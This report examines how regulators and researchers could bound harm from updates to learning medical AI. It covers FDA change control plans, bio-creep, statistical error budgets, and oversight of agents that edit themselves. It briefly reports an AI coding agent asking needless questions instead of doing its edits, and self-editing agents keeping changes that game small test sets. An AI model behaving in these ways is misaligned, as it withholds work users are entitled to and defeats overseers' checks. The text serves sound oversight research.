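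The maker first writes down its criteria for acceptable risk. It then identifies how the device could harm someone and estimates how severe and how likely each harm is. If a risk fails the criteria, the maker tries to reduce it, preferably by changing the design, otherwise by adding safeguards or, as a last resort, by warning and training users. The risk that remains is called residual risk. If it still fails the criteria and the maker can't practicably reduce it further, the maker may proceed only if the medical benefit outweighs it. The maker then weighs the device's overall residual risk against its benefits, and revisits these judgements as it collects data from the device's use.

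A maker could follow all these steps for the hospital's alert system and still overlook the harm from updates. If one miss in ten is fatal, the system's 100 misses a year cause 10 deaths, or one per 10,000 patients. Using the full error budget would raise deaths to 11 a year. Makers often sort probabilities into bands that each span a factor of ten. In a band from one in 10,000 to one in 1,000, deaths could rise from 10 to almost 100 a year without changing the rating. To avoid this, the maker could treat deterioration caused by an update as a separate hazard with its own limit.

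Estimating the probability is also harder for a system that changes. *AI in imaging* quotes an FDA-recognised companion guide to ISO 14971 for machine learning, which warns that makers can judge the risks of other devices from experience but lack that experience with AI. A plan for future updates makes the problem worse, because the maker has to estimate how often versions that don't exist yet will fail.

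### Where a numerical budget would fit

The hospital's error budget could go into a PCCP without any change in the law. A hypothetical plan for the alert system might contain these limits.

| Part of the plan | Possible entry |
|---|---|
| Description of modifications | Weekly retraining on confirmed cases, with no new inputs or types of patient |
| Modification protocol: testing | Sensitivity at most one percentage point below the original, and a separate limit on false alarms |
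| Modification protocol: updating and monitoring | Stop updating and restore the original version after 10 extra misses in a year |
| Impact assessment | About one expected death a year if updates use the whole budget |

In its guidance, the FDA recommends that makers define acceptance criteria in advance and make them specific whenever possible, as the limit in the testing row is. It also asks whether makers will have criteria for returning to an earlier version, and the 10-miss limit would be one of these. But it does not ask for a limit on the total harm that updates may cause over a year or over the life of the device. Section 515C lets the agency set performance requirements for changes under a plan, which looks broad enough for it to require such a limit.

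### The Fibresolve update

IMVARIA has used such a plan for Fibresolve, software that analyses chest scans to help doctors identify idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a scarring lung disease easily confused with more than 200 others. The FDA authorised Fibresolve in 2024. The maker's own study, *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* (Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues, 2026), compared the 2024 version with its successor.

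Version 1 uses only the scan. Version 2 adds a second model that also uses the patient's age, sex and forced vital capacity (the amount of air a person can breathe out after a full breath). Version 2 combines the two models' results, or uses version 1 alone if any of the extra information is missing.

Under the plan, version 2 had to meet the original's targets of sensitivity above 30% and specificity (the share of patients without the disease whom it correctly clears) above 80%. It also had to be non-inferior to version 1, which meant showing, with the usual statistical confidence, that it was no more than 10 percentage points worse on either measure. The researchers ran both versions on the same 300 patients, 83 of whom had the disease.

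| Measure | Version 1 | Version 2 | Difference in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 41.0% (34 of 83) | 44.6% (37 of 83) | +3.6 (−1.2 to +9.1) |
| Specificity | 86.6% (188 of 217) | 88.0% (191 of 217) | +1.4 (−0.5 to +3.7) |

Version 2 passed easily, since neither interval comes close to −10. On the thin-slice scans the software is intended for, it found 23 of 40 cases, compared with 22 for version 1, and correctly cleared 82 of 97 other patients, compared with 80. The researchers acknowledge that these gains are small enough to be due to chance. Both versions found only 11.8% of cases among patients whose lungs still worked well, so neither was much use for that group.

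The two versions disagreed on 10 of the 300 patients. The published figures imply that version 2 corrected eight of version 1's errors (four missed cases and four false positives) and introduced two new ones (one missed case and one false positive). An error budget would count this as a net improvement of six if gains could offset losses, and as two errors if they could not.

The 10-point margin on sensitivity is generous, since version 2 could have found nearly a quarter fewer cases than version 1 and still have counted as no worse. The maker based the margin on the lower end of the uncertainty range for version 1's performance. With a smaller original study, that range would have been wider and the same method would have justified an even looser margin. In the hospital example, a 10-point loss of sensitivity would mean 100 extra misses a year, ten times the budget.

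Narrow margins require far more data. Suppose the old and new alert systems are equally good but disagree on 5% of patients with the condition. To have an 80% chance of showing that the new one is at most one percentage point worse, the maker would need data on about 3,100 patients with the condition, which would take roughly three years to collect at this hospital. The maker could pool cases from many hospitals, but even that might not be enough for a rare disease.

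The choice of patients also limits what the Fibresolve result means. Using the same 300 patients for both versions makes the comparison fair and efficient. But their cases were collected between 2005 and 2018, so the test can't show how well either version works on today's patients. If a maker reuses the same cases for successive versions, its developers may also gradually learn what does well on them. The FDA asks makers how they will prevent that.

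IMVARIA trained the new component of version 2 on the same group of patients as version 1, and people decided what to add, so version 2 did not learn from use. The update shows that a maker can improve a device under a plan and test the change against a limit it set beforehand, but provides no evidence about a device that updates itself every week.

### Why few makers use the plans

*Use and public reporting of predetermined change control plans*, a research letter in JAMA Health Forum by Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues (2026), identified 794 AI devices that the FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025. Of these, 43 (5.4%) had such a plan, the first dating from the third quarter of 2023.

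Public documents often left out part of the plan, according to Eglovitch's summary, *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (2026). They included a list of modifications for 90% of the plans, a modification protocol for 83%, arrangements for notifying users for 74% and an impact assessment for 72%. They included all four for only 72%. A hospital could not find all the main elements of more than a quarter of the plans, let alone judge whether the acceptance criteria suited its patients. The FDA recommends that makers publish a summary of their tests and performance requirements, but allows them to withhold trade secrets.

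Medtech Insight gives a higher figure of about 107 devices with plans, which may include devices without AI because section 515C also covers them.

Dabek and colleagues regard the low uptake as a possible missed opportunity and attribute it to "unidentified barriers". They found that makers with differing levels of experience had obtained authorisation for plans, so inexperience does not seem to be the main obstacle. Timing probably explains part of the low uptake, because the FDA did not issue its final guidance until nearly two years into the three-year period. Some makers may not intend to retrain their devices, or may make only small changes that need no application.

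Makers may also have little incentive to seek advance approval. A maker has to design tests for changes it may never make, and then risks legal trouble if it departs from them. Most AI devices reach the market through the 510(k) route, which requires the maker to show that a device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. A company that updates its product once every two years may find it simpler to apply again. If that is the main reason for low uptake, uptake should rise as makers update more often.

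### The European route

The EU's AI Act has a similar exception in its rules for high-risk systems, which include most medical AI that needs an outside body's approval. Article 43(4) requires a new conformity assessment, the check a product must pass before sale, after a "substantial modification". Article 3(23) defines this as a change that the provider did not foresee or plan in the first assessment and that affects compliance with the Act or alters the system's intended purpose. Under Article 43(4), changes to a system that continues to learn, and to its performance, don't count as substantial if the provider determined them in advance and described them in the technical documentation.

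Nobody can predict exactly how a learning system will perform, so a provider would presumably have to specify a range. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* points out that the Act does not specify how detailed the description must be. Without further guidance, one assessor might accept "retraining on new patient data" while another might require limits for each patient group.

Medical devices must also comply with the EU's Medical Device Regulation, which has no direct equivalent of substantial modification. Under that regulation, makers manage changes through their own quality systems and the oversight of a notified body, an organisation authorised to certify devices. A change that avoids a new assessment under the AI Act may therefore still need the notified body's approval. The maker would save time only if the notified body agreed in advance to accept the planned changes under both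 laws.

Article 15(4) addresses the risk of feedback loops in systems that keep learning, where biased outputs influence the data the system later learns from. Providers must eliminate or reduce that risk as far as possible and take suitable measures against any loops that remain. The article sets no numerical limit.

The hospital's alert system could easily develop such a loop. Suppose doctors test every patient the system flags but few of the others, so that only 40 of the 100 missed cases are diagnosed. The records will show that the system caught 900 of 940 patients with the condition, a sensitivity of almost 96% instead of the true 90%. They will also list the 60 undiagnosed patients as healthy. If the maker retrains on those records, the system will learn to miss similar patients, and a test based on the same records will not reveal the problem. A maker can counter this by testing a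 random sample of patients whom the system did not flag, though that costs money and subjects some healthy people to unnecessary tests.

These rules do not yet apply to medical devices. They were due to apply to AI in regulated products from 2 August 2027, but EU legislators postponed this to 2 August 2028 in the 2026 amendments. Until then, a maker of medical AI in Europe has to manage updates under the Medical Device Regulation. For high-risk systems that the Act lists by use, such as software for hiring or credit scoring, the new date is 2 December 2027.

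### Harm the plan did not anticipate

Approving changes in advance works best when the maker knows what could go wrong. The plan for the alert system might limit missed cases and false alarms but not how late the alert can arrive. An update could then meet every limit but raise the alarm six hours later than before, when treatment is less effective. Cursor's Composer developed a similar fault when it learned to ask needless questions instead of making risky edits. Testing only the quality of its edits might not have caught this.

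The FDA can reduce this danger by rejecting vague plans and insisting on broad tests. Both measures would work less well for a general-purpose model, because its maker could not list all its uses. The FDA had apparently authorised no device based on generative AI by June 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service. In August the FDA (2026) asked for comments on how to assess and monitor such devices.

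A PCCP can also set no limit on the total harm from updates. The FDA recommends comparing every version with the original device, which limits bio-creep, the accumulation of small losses over many updates. But this comparison limits the error rate, not the total number of errors. An alert system that stayed one percentage point below its original sensitivity would pass every test and still miss 50 more cases over five years.

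More frequent updates also give harmful versions more chances to pass the test. If about one in 200 attempted updates results in the release of a harmful version, the chance of at least one such release in a year is about 2% with quarterly attempts and 23% with weekly ones. A regulator who approved the procedure expecting quarterly updates would have accepted a much smaller risk than patients face on a weekly schedule. The FDA asks makers to state how often they expect to update, so it could set a stricter test for those who plan more frequent updates.

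In the impact assessment, the maker considers the combined effect of all planned changes before making any of them, but does not keep a running count of the harm they cause. Each plan also covers only one device. A hospital with 20 AI devices, each allowed 10 extra misses a year, could have 200 extra misses a year without any maker exceeding its limit, and no plan would require anyone to add them up.

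## The case for a statistical limit on bad updates

Risk builds up with frequent updates, as it does when statisticians run many tests. Statisticians usually fix the total chance of error first and then divide it among the tests. For a learning system, this approach would allow new versions to go into use without individual review, as long as the chance of accepting a bad version stayed below a limit for the whole series.

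Such a test takes less foresight than a predetermined change control plan (PCCP). The maker doesn't have to list its changes in advance, because the test measures only how well each version performs. A maker could also include the test in its PCCP.

### How small losses add up

The FDA's 2019 discussion paper left open how a maker should decide which updates to release. In *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019) treat that decision as a series of statistical tests and simulate several rules for making it. They judge each version by its sensitivity and specificity. An update is acceptable if it is better than an older version on at least one of the two and no more than a set margin worse on the other.

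Suppose the margin is five percentage points and the maker compares each version only with the one before. One update lowers sensitivity by 2.5 points and raises specificity by 1.25. The next lowers specificity by 2.5 points and raises sensitivity by 1.25. Both updates fall within the margin, but together they lower each measure by 1.25 points. After 16 such updates, the system has lost 10 points on both measures, and the hospital misses 100 more patients a year. This is bio-creep, a term from drug research for what happens when each trial compares a new drug with the last one judged no worse than its predecessor.

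Bio-creep can happen without bad intentions. A maker might want a simpler or cheaper model that uses fewer inputs, or might repeatedly fit its model too closely to the training data. But Feng and colleagues point out that companies have changed medical products mainly to keep prices high or to hinder competitors, who then have to compare their products with one that keeps changing.

If each version is compared only with a poor original, later versions can improve a great deal and then lose all of that improvement without failing a test. The FDA recommends comparing each update with both the original and the previous version, which prevents a large fall below the original but still lets a system lose its gains in small steps. Feng and colleagues would compare each update with every version approved so far. If every test result is correct, the version in use is never more than one margin below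 the best approved version on either measure.

### A budget for wrong approvals

Any test based on a sample will sometimes pass an update that should fail. The test's level is the highest chance of this error that the user will accept, often 5%. If a developer runs 15 independent tests at that level on updates that only just deserve to fail, the chance of approving at least one is 1 − 0.95^15, or 54%.

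Feng and colleagues propose a limit on the bad approval count, the expected number of bad approvals within a window of recent updates. An approval is bad if the new version is unacceptable compared with any version approved before it. With a limit of 0.2 and a window of 15 updates, the maker could divide the limit equally and run each test at a significance level of about 1.3%. The chance of one or more bad approvals in the window would then be at most 20%.

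Each test uses up part of the limit, and the maker gets that part back when the test drops out of the window. With an endless window, the maker gets nothing back, so what remains of the limit shrinks until even good updates have almost no chance of passing. A short window avoids this but allows more errors in the long run. For the hospital's system, a limit of 0.2 per 15 updates allows about 0.7 bad approvals a year if updates are weekly and about 0.05 if they are quarterly.

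Their other measure, the bad approval ratio, allows more bad approvals if the maker's product keeps improving. It divides the number of bad approvals by one plus the number of new benchmarks in the window. A benchmark is an approved version that has proved better than the previous benchmark on the metrics that count. With a limit of 0.2 and two new benchmarks, the maker may have 0.6 expected bad approvals instead of the 0.2 allowed with no new benchmarks. A similar ratio limits how often a version wrongly becomes a benchmark. Feng and colleagues count benchmarks instead of approvals because a maker could inflate the number of approvals by switching back and forth between two equally good versions.

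The ratios suit a product whose performance may dip occasionally as long as it improves overall. They are harder to defend in a hospital, where the patients harmed during a dip may not be the ones who benefit from the next improvement.

### Six policies compared

Feng and colleagues simulated six approval policies, running each simulation 50 times with a five-point margin on both measures. Two of the policies use the error limits just described, with a limit of 0.2 and a window of 15. The table shows sensitivity under three patterns of proposed updates. The results for specificity were much the same.

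| Policy | Updates slowly get worse: final sensitivity | Updates improve, then alternately worsen and improve: final sensitivity | Retraining on growing data: average over the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve everything | no better than chance | 71.1% | 92.2% |
| Test at 5% against the last version | 71.5% | 80.1% | 84.0% |
| Test at 5% against the first version | 77.9% | 74.9% | 84.5% |
| Limit the bad approval count | 77.8% | 79.9% | 82.5% |
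| Limit the bad approval and benchmark ratios | 77.7% | 79.9% | 82.5% |
| Never update | 78.8% | 69.7% | 57.4% |

When the maker proposed slowly worsening versions, comparing each one only with the last version let through about nine bad updates and lowered sensitivity by seven points. Comparing them with the first version worked well in that pattern but badly in the second. There it approved 42 updates, because almost anything was acceptable compared with a weak original. The two policies with error limits did well in both patterns, but they improved more slowly in the third, where approving everything was best and never updating was by far the worst.

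No policy performed best in every pattern, and the rule prone to bio-creep came out slightly ahead in the second. The error limits are best understood as insurance for a maker or regulator who doesn't know in advance whether the proposed updates will be any good.

These figures also depend heavily on the margin. In the hospital example, a five-point loss of sensitivity means 50 extra misses a year against a budget of 10, yet approving an update that caused such a loss could count as correct. Cutting the margin to one point would reduce the permitted loss to 10 misses a year, but the test would then need far more data, about 3,100 patients with the condition at the 5% level, as before, and about 4,700 at the 1.3% level. To collect 4,700 every week, the maker would have to pool data from about 240 hospitals of this size.

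### When patients change

The error limits assume that the patients and the data source stay the same. Feng and colleagues simulated a case where the ranking of versions changes over time, so that an update looks better than the current version at times but is worse on average. The policy that limits the number of bad approvals ended with a sensitivity of 63%, compared with 77% for never updating.

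*Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (Feng, 2020) proposes an approval method that learns how cautious to be. It starts with a range of strategies, from quick and lenient to slow and strict, and shifts its weight towards those that would have worked best on recent cases. When updates tend to help and the patient population changes little, it approves quickly. When performance often drops, it approves slowly and abstains from giving a prediction more often.

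Abstaining has a fixed cost, δ, on a scale where the worst error costs 1. The method excludes any version whose estimated error might be much higher than that cost. Over *T* periods, the average expected loss then satisfies

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\text{loss}_t \le \delta+\epsilon$$

where ε is a margin that the regulator or maker chooses. If every error costs 1, abstaining costs 0.1 and the margin is 0.02, the total expected loss over 1,000 patients is at most 120. The system could reach that limit by making 120 errors, whereas abstaining for every patient would cost 100.

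The guarantee holds only if patients change gradually enough that no version's error rate moves away from its recent average by more than a known amount. A sudden change like the COVID-19 pandemic could easily break that condition. The method also requires a new random sample of correctly diagnosed patients in every period. Because the limit applies to the average over the whole run, a very bad month can still fit within it if the other months are good. If the hospital's alert system abstained, it would leave the patient to the doctors, and how much that matters depends on how busy they are.

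### Tests that allow repeated looks

People who test updates want to watch the results as they come in and stop once the answer is clear. Ordinary tests don't allow this, because their error rates hold only if the number of cases is fixed beforehand. Usama and Qadir (2026), in *Where Did the Update Go?*, simulated a tester who recalculates an ordinary 5% bound after every five cases and stops when the bound looks good enough. That tester wrongly passed 33% of updates that were exactly at the limit. An anytime-valid test, whose error guarantee holds however often the tester looks and whenever they stop, wrongly passed 3.3% or fewer.

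One way to build such a test is to imagine a gambler who bets that the new version is better. The gambler starts with one unit of money. Whenever the two versions disagree on a case, the gambler stakes a fraction λ of the money on the new version being right. Cases on which they agree change nothing. After *n* disagreements the gambler has

$$E_n=\prod_{i=1}^{n}(1+\lambda X_i)$$

where *X_i* is +1 if the new version was right and −1 if the old one was. The tester accepts the update once *E_n* reaches 1/α, where α is the level of the test.

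If the new version is no better, the gambler cannot expect to gain on any bet. The chance that such a gambler ever multiplies the starting money by 20 is then at most one in 20, by a result called Ville's inequality. This limit holds for the whole game, so the tester may check the results after every case.

With bets of half the money and a significance level of 5%, the new version has to win at least eight disagreements to pass, because the money must grow 20-fold and 1.5^7 ≈ 17 while 1.5^8 ≈ 26. Each loss takes nearly two more wins to offset. At the hospital, two versions that disagree on 5% of patients with the condition would produce about one disagreement a week, so even an update that won every time would need about eight weeks to pass.

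### Statistical Gödel Machines

In 2003 Jürgen Schmidhuber described the Gödel machine, a program that rewrites itself only after formally proving that the change is useful. Such proofs are hard to find for systems that learn from noisy data. *Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) replaces the proof with a statistical test.

The system first runs a quick screening of a proposed change. It then freezes the candidate, sets the significance level of its confirmation test, and draws new test data. It adopts the change only if the test shows an improvement over the version in use. The levels α₁, α₂, α₃ and so on must add up to no more than a total budget δ, and each attempt uses up its share whether or not it succeeds.

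The main theorem is that the chance of ever adopting a change that is no improvement is at most δ, no matter how many changes the system tries. The proof is short. Let *F_k* be the event that candidate *k* is no improvement but passes anyway. Because the system chose the candidate before it drew the test data, the test guarantees that the probability of *F_k* is at most α_k. The chance that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their chances, so

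$$P\Big(\bigcup_k F_k\Big)\le\sum_k P(F_k)\le\sum_k \alpha_k\le\delta$$

The attempts don't have to be independent. Each one may depend on everything that happened earlier, as it must in a system that learns.

To allow unlimited attempts, the system can set α_k = δ/(*k*(*k* + 1)), which adds up to δ over all attempts. With a lifetime budget of 5%, the first test has a level of 2.5% and the tenth about 0.045%. The gambler who needed eight straight wins at the 5% level would need 19 on the tenth attempt. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that Feng and colleagues' bad approval count gives a similar lifetime guarantee if the window is endless.

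The method was tested on a small numerical problem, using a program that calculates integrals and can adjust how finely it divides an interval. There were 2,000 runs, each with 40 proposed changes. In 76.5% of runs, a version that relied on screening alone, with eight sampled problems per decision, made at least one change that was not an improvement. With confirmation tests there were no such errors, and the share of problems solved rose from 75.8% to 77.7%. The tests required about 8.9 times as many evaluations.

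This is good evidence for confirming changes on new data, but it provides little evidence about the lifetime budget. A simpler rule that tested every change at the 5% level also made no errors, and it used fewer evaluations. In a second set of simulations, the lifetime budget reduced the share of runs with an error from 3–4% to about 0.2%. But nearly all of those errors were changes that made no difference, and the lifetime budget also rejected more changes that would have helped.

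Wu and colleagues also tried the method on an image classifier. The method accepted an update that gained about 12 points on 25,000 test comparisons. It then rejected another that had looked 0.4 points better during development, because the advantage disappeared in the confirmation test.

### Tests on agents that edit themselves

AI agents can improve themselves by editing their own instructions, and many keep any edit that raises their score on a small set of test problems. *PACE* (ZayxShawn, 2026) measured how often this goes wrong. Small language models worked on school mathematics problems while another model suggested changes to their instructions. The usual rule judged each change by comparing scores on the same 40 problems, and the researcher checked each accepted change on 120 others.

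When the suggestions included one real improvement, 30–42% of the changes accepted under the usual rule brought no gain on the other problems. PACE, which applies the betting test to each change, accepted only the real improvement. When no large improvement was available, the agents still accepted 13 to 21 changes per run under the usual rule, and 72–100% of these brought no gain. The weakest model lost 4.9 points of accuracy. PACE accepted fewer than one change per run under the same conditions.

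The PACE guarantee covers each change separately. At a 5% level, 100 worthless suggestions could lead to as many as five wrong acceptances. ZayxShawn tried a correction for the number of tests and found that it sometimes rejected the real improvement. PACE also misses some small gains, capturing 14 points of an available 18-point improvement. These results come from three to five runs per setting with small models, but they agree with Wu and colleagues' finding that a proper test of each change prevents most of the errors. The case for adding a lifetime budget still rests more on mathematics than on experiments.

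However, testing whether an edit fixes its intended problem is not enough. In *Self-Healing Harness for Runtime Oversight of Agent Self-Modification* (Tayebati, Kumar and colleagues, 2026), agents wrote new rules for themselves after failures, and a separate program that they could not edit controlled which rules were kept. Where possible, the program replayed up to three earlier failures and up to two cases that had gone well. It kept a rule only if it improved at least one failure and made no replayed case noticeably worse on any measure.

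The program rejected 383 rules based on such replays. Of these, 211 (55%) fixed their target but broke something that used to work. The true number of harmful rules was probably higher, since checking two successful cases will miss many side effects.

Even rules that passed could do harm together. In one run, the agent did better than an unmodified agent when it had 13 rules but worse when it had 70, all of which had passed individually. The program also rechecked the whole collection against stored cases, but it looked only for drops of at least five points in a single case and missed small losses spread over many tasks. This resembles bio-creep, except that the losses came from the rules in combination.

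*A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* (Cai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows when gains on failed tasks outweigh possible losses elsewhere. Suppose an agent fails 20% of its tasks, and the test allows an average change of five points on the other 80%. Those changes could lower the overall score by four points, so an edit must fix more than one in five failed tasks to guarantee a net gain. If the agent fails only 5% of its tasks, the edit must fix more than 95% of them. A rule that assumes the largest permitted losses will therefore stop approving improvements as the agent gets better. Measuring the actual losses lets the agent improve further before that happens, but it requires more testing.

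### Strict tests can stop useful learning

Ma and Wu (2026) argue in *When Validation Stops Learning* that researchers should count the good updates a test rejects as well as the bad ones it accepts. One standard test they examined needs 4,229 paired trials for each of three skills to show that a robot's performance has fallen by no more than five points, even if the new version behaves exactly like the old one. Running both versions on all three skills takes 25,374 trials, more than their largest budget of 20,000.

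One study compared several tests for approving updates in a simple simulation of a robot that learns to push objects. With 2,000 trials per update, the standard test approved none of 256 updates. A better test, which accounts for how rarely the old and new versions disagree, approved 81, and none of these broke the limits. But when the decisions affected what the robot learned next, the better test missed 60.4% of the opportunities for a worthwhile update, and the robot ended with a success rate of 59.6%. The robot reached 100% without any test when it used replay, which means training on stored examples of old tasks along with new ones.

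That result seriously challenges the statistical position, because the untested updates caused no loss of old skills. But the simulated tasks were well suited to replay. Another untested method, which trained only on the newest task, finished at 28.1%, below the 31.4% scored by a robot that never learned anything new. Testing is most useful when nobody knows whether the learning method is reliable, and a maker may not know that until it has run the tests.

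More data also helps. With 20,000 trials per update, the better test approved 229 of the 256 updates. Under a lifetime budget, the amount of data needed per update grows much more slowly than the allowed error level shrinks. If the hospital used the δ/(*k*(*k* + 1)) schedule with a one-point margin, the level would fall more than a thousandfold between the first update and the fifty-second, while the number of patients with the condition needed for the test would roughly triple, from about 3,900 to about 12,400.

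A statistical limit can still be impractical. Sengupta (2026), in *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates*, built a coding agent with a test based on Statistical Gödel Machines but left the test out of the live coding trials because it took too long. Wu and colleagues prove that if each test can supply only a limited amount of evidence, a system with a lifetime error budget will eventually stop accepting changes. Feng and colleagues suggest a compromise in which experts review the system thoroughly every couple of years and an automatic policy handles the updates in between.

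The conflict is mildest where a maker can produce test cases by simulation. Sun, Zeng and Wang (2026), in *Lifetime-valid decisions by continually evolving AI analysts*, studied two AI systems that analyse data. One decides whether two drug products deliver the same substance to the body in the same way, and the other decides whether a new feature in a shopping app increases sales. In each of ten rounds, a language model proposed one change to each system. Every new version had to pass a test, on newly simulated data, that it would rarely claim a nonexistent effect. The chance of ever deploying a version that made such false claims too often was at most 0.5%.

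| | Drug comparison | Shopping app |
|---|---|---|
| Highest rate of false claims without the check | 9.8% | 18.3% |
| Highest rate with the check (target 5%) | 4.5% | 4.4% |
| Share kept of the detection power that the best valid updates gave | 82% | 96% |

In one run, the language model proposed checking the sales data every day, which would have raised the rate of false claims to 17%. After the check rejected this, the model devised an early-decision rule that passed. Sun and colleagues also tried accepting any change that improved the system's ability to detect real effects, and the rate of false claims in the shopping example reached 81.7%. A test has to measure the harm that the budget is meant to limit, because improvement on another measure can hide that harm.

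### The need for fresh, representative data

Lifetime guarantees fail if the test data are old, wrongly labelled or unlike current cases. In an extreme example of reuse from Sun and colleagues, a version that has memorised the correct answers to a stored set of test cases would pass perfectly but could be wrong about every new case. Wu and colleagues allow repeated random draws from a large fixed pool, but their guarantee covers performance on that pool, not on future patients. Sun and colleagues' guarantee covers only the situations they simulated, and the rate of false claims rose to as much as 5.8% in a few other situations.

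An agent that produces its own training data and helps to judge its own work is a harder case. Sengupta notes that the usual theorems assume that tasks and evaluators come from outside the learner, and leaves open whether the theorems hold without that assumption. Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2025), in *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents*, identify another danger that exists even with good data. If an agent is allowed to make its model more flexible whenever this raises its score, it can end up with a model that fits almost any set of examples and has learned nothing general from them. They prove that learning is guaranteed for every kind of data only if all the models the agent could reach have limited flexibility, and they propose capping flexibility in addition to using a test. The hospital's system would meet this condition if each update retrained a model of the same design.

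For a hospital, the most common obstacle to testing an update is the wait for reliable diagnoses. Usama and Qadir avoid this wait by testing whether the new version decides differently from the old one, which requires no diagnosis. Before training an update to a language model, the developer declares which kinds of question it should affect. An anytime-valid test on ordinary traffic then checks that the model's answers have changed for no more than, say, 2% of other questions. If no answers change outside the declared area, 451 questions are enough to certify that limit. The developer can add the limits for successive updates to bound the total drift.

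Few ordinary updates would pass. When Usama and Qadir trained models on narrow tasks, only about 7–36% of the changed answers were in the declared area. One medical update changed 9.9% of answers to non-medical questions, and 7.7% of those answers switched between right and wrong. A normal accuracy test would have missed this because accuracy on those questions rose by 1.1 points.

They could fix much of this by also training the new model to reproduce the old model's decisions on unlabelled questions. Many updates could then be certified at the 5% limit with a few hundred to a few thousand questions. However, one model lost part of a small medical gain. The method did not work for open-ended chat, where processing the same requests in different batches changed the substance of 11–21% of an unchanged model's responses.

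Such a certificate limits how many decisions change, which is only loosely related to harm. A 2% limit would allow different decisions for 2,000 of the hospital's 100,000 patients a year, and those could include all 900 patients whose condition the system now detects. The maker would have to check patients with the condition separately, which requires their diagnoses.

### Average performance and rare severe harm

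Wu and colleagues state that their guarantee does not limit catastrophic losses, because it concerns average performance. Suppose an update to the alert system catches 15 more patients a year with the common form of the condition but misses the five with a rare and deadly form, all of whom the old version caught. Sensitivity would still rise by one point, so approving the update based on a test of sensitivity would be correct and would not count as an error against the statistical budget.

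A maker who knows about the rare form can give it a separate test and its own share of the budget. Among 3,100 test patients with the condition, about 15 would have the rare form, enough to reveal that the new version misses them all. A maker can't design a separate test for harms that nobody has thought of, and 3,100 patients are too few to detect much rarer harms reliably. If a fault affects one patient in 10,000, a sample of 3,100 has only about a 27% chance of including at least one case. To be 95% confident that the rate is below one in 10,000, the maker would have to find no cases among about 30,000 patients with the condition, and this hospital would take 30 years to see that many.

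Another option is to include severe harms in the score itself, so that a death counts, for example, 1,000 times as much as a late diagnosis. But these tests need scores with a fixed range, and if a death marks the end of that range, a late diagnosis takes up only a thousandth of it. Under Wu and colleagues' general formula, the number of cases needed to detect a given improvement grows with the square of the range, so it could rise as much as a millionfold. Tests that account for how rarely deaths occur would need fewer cases, but still far more than if the score left out severe harms.

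## The case for allowing no irreparable errors

Statistical limits protect poorly against rare, severe harm, because the tests need more patients than most makers will ever see. Some researchers would set a separate budget, close to zero, for the total chance of an irreparable error over the whole time the system is in use. The other limits would cover ordinary mistakes.

Learners usually find out that an action is dangerous by trying it, which a budget of no irreparable errors almost entirely forbids. A learner can stay within this budget only if it has a safe fallback or someone to ask.

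### Staying close to a known safe policy

A mild version of the idea limits how far a learner may fall behind an existing policy, a rule that fixes what to do in each situation. Wu, Shariff and colleagues (2016), in *Conservative Bandits*, imagine a company that wants to try new designs for its website but can't afford to lose more than 10% of its revenue at any time. The learner has a running budget, *B_t*, which must not be negative after any round *t*:

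$$B_t=\sum_{s=1}^{t}\big(r_s-(1-\alpha)\,d_s\big)\ \ge\ 0$$

Here *r_s* is the reward the learner earns in round *s*, *d_s* is the reward the default (the existing design) would have earned in that round, and α is the share of the default's reward the learner may lose, which is 0.1 for this company. Choosing the default adds to the budget, and trying something much worse reduces it.

Suppose the default treatment cures 80% of patients and α is again 0.1, so the learner must average at least 0.72 cures per patient. Each patient given the default adds 0.08 to the budget on average, while a new treatment that cured nobody would use up 0.72 per patient. A learner with no data on the new treatment must therefore give the default to nine patients for each patient who gets the new one. As evidence accumulates that the new treatment works, the worst plausible loss shrinks and the learner can try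 it more often.

The algorithm starts with the option that UCB, the bandit method described earlier, would pick. It makes a pessimistic estimate of the budget after that choice and uses the default instead if the estimate is negative. A simpler method would use the default until the budget could cover all later experiments, but this multiplies the regret. Wu and colleagues' method only adds a fixed term, and they prove that some such extra regret is unavoidable.

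Under the constraint, a death counts like any other loss, so a long run of routine successes can offset one. *Multi-Task Representation Learning for Conservative Linear Bandits* (2026) uses a stricter constraint that applies in every round, so earlier gains can't offset later losses. But it still limits only the expected reward, which a small chance of disaster may hardly change. Another problem is that when actions affect later situations, going back to the default may not rebuild the budget straight away, according to *Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2020). For example, a patient harmed by a new treatment doesn't recover just because the doctor resumes the old one.

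Constrained reinforcement learning measures harm separately from reward at each step, and requires that the expected total harm in an attempt, called an episode, not exceed a set limit. Several earlier algorithms let the total violation of this limit grow like the square root of the number of episodes, or about 1,000 units over a million episodes. *Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) presents an algorithm that reduces the total violation to zero, with a probability as close to 1 as the designer wants.

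The learner must start with a strictly safe policy, one whose expected cost *c*₀ is below the limit τ. It follows that policy until it has enough data to consider others. It then picks the policy with the highest optimistic estimate of reward among those whose pessimistic estimate of cost is within the limit. For long runs, the bound on its regret is proportional to 1/(τ − *c*₀), so halving the safety margin doubles the bound. If the designer knows only that a strictly safe policy exists and what its expected cost is, the total violation can still stay below a constant that doesn't depend on the number of episodes, but that total lets very safe episodes offset unsafe ones.

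Both results assume that the learner starts afresh after each episode and can observe the safety costs. Assuming a known safe policy is also a strong assumption, though *Learning Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints* (2024) defends it, arguing that real applications commonly have a "do-nothing" policy that violates no constraint. *Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still describes it as standard when the goal is zero violation throughout learning.

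Doing nothing is usually safe for a coding agent, but a car in fast traffic can't safely stop. A hospital alert system that does nothing misses every patient it should flag, so its best fallback would be the last tested version. A system that never violates its limit can still cause harm, because the limit itself may allow some deaths.

### Why trial and error can't be safe

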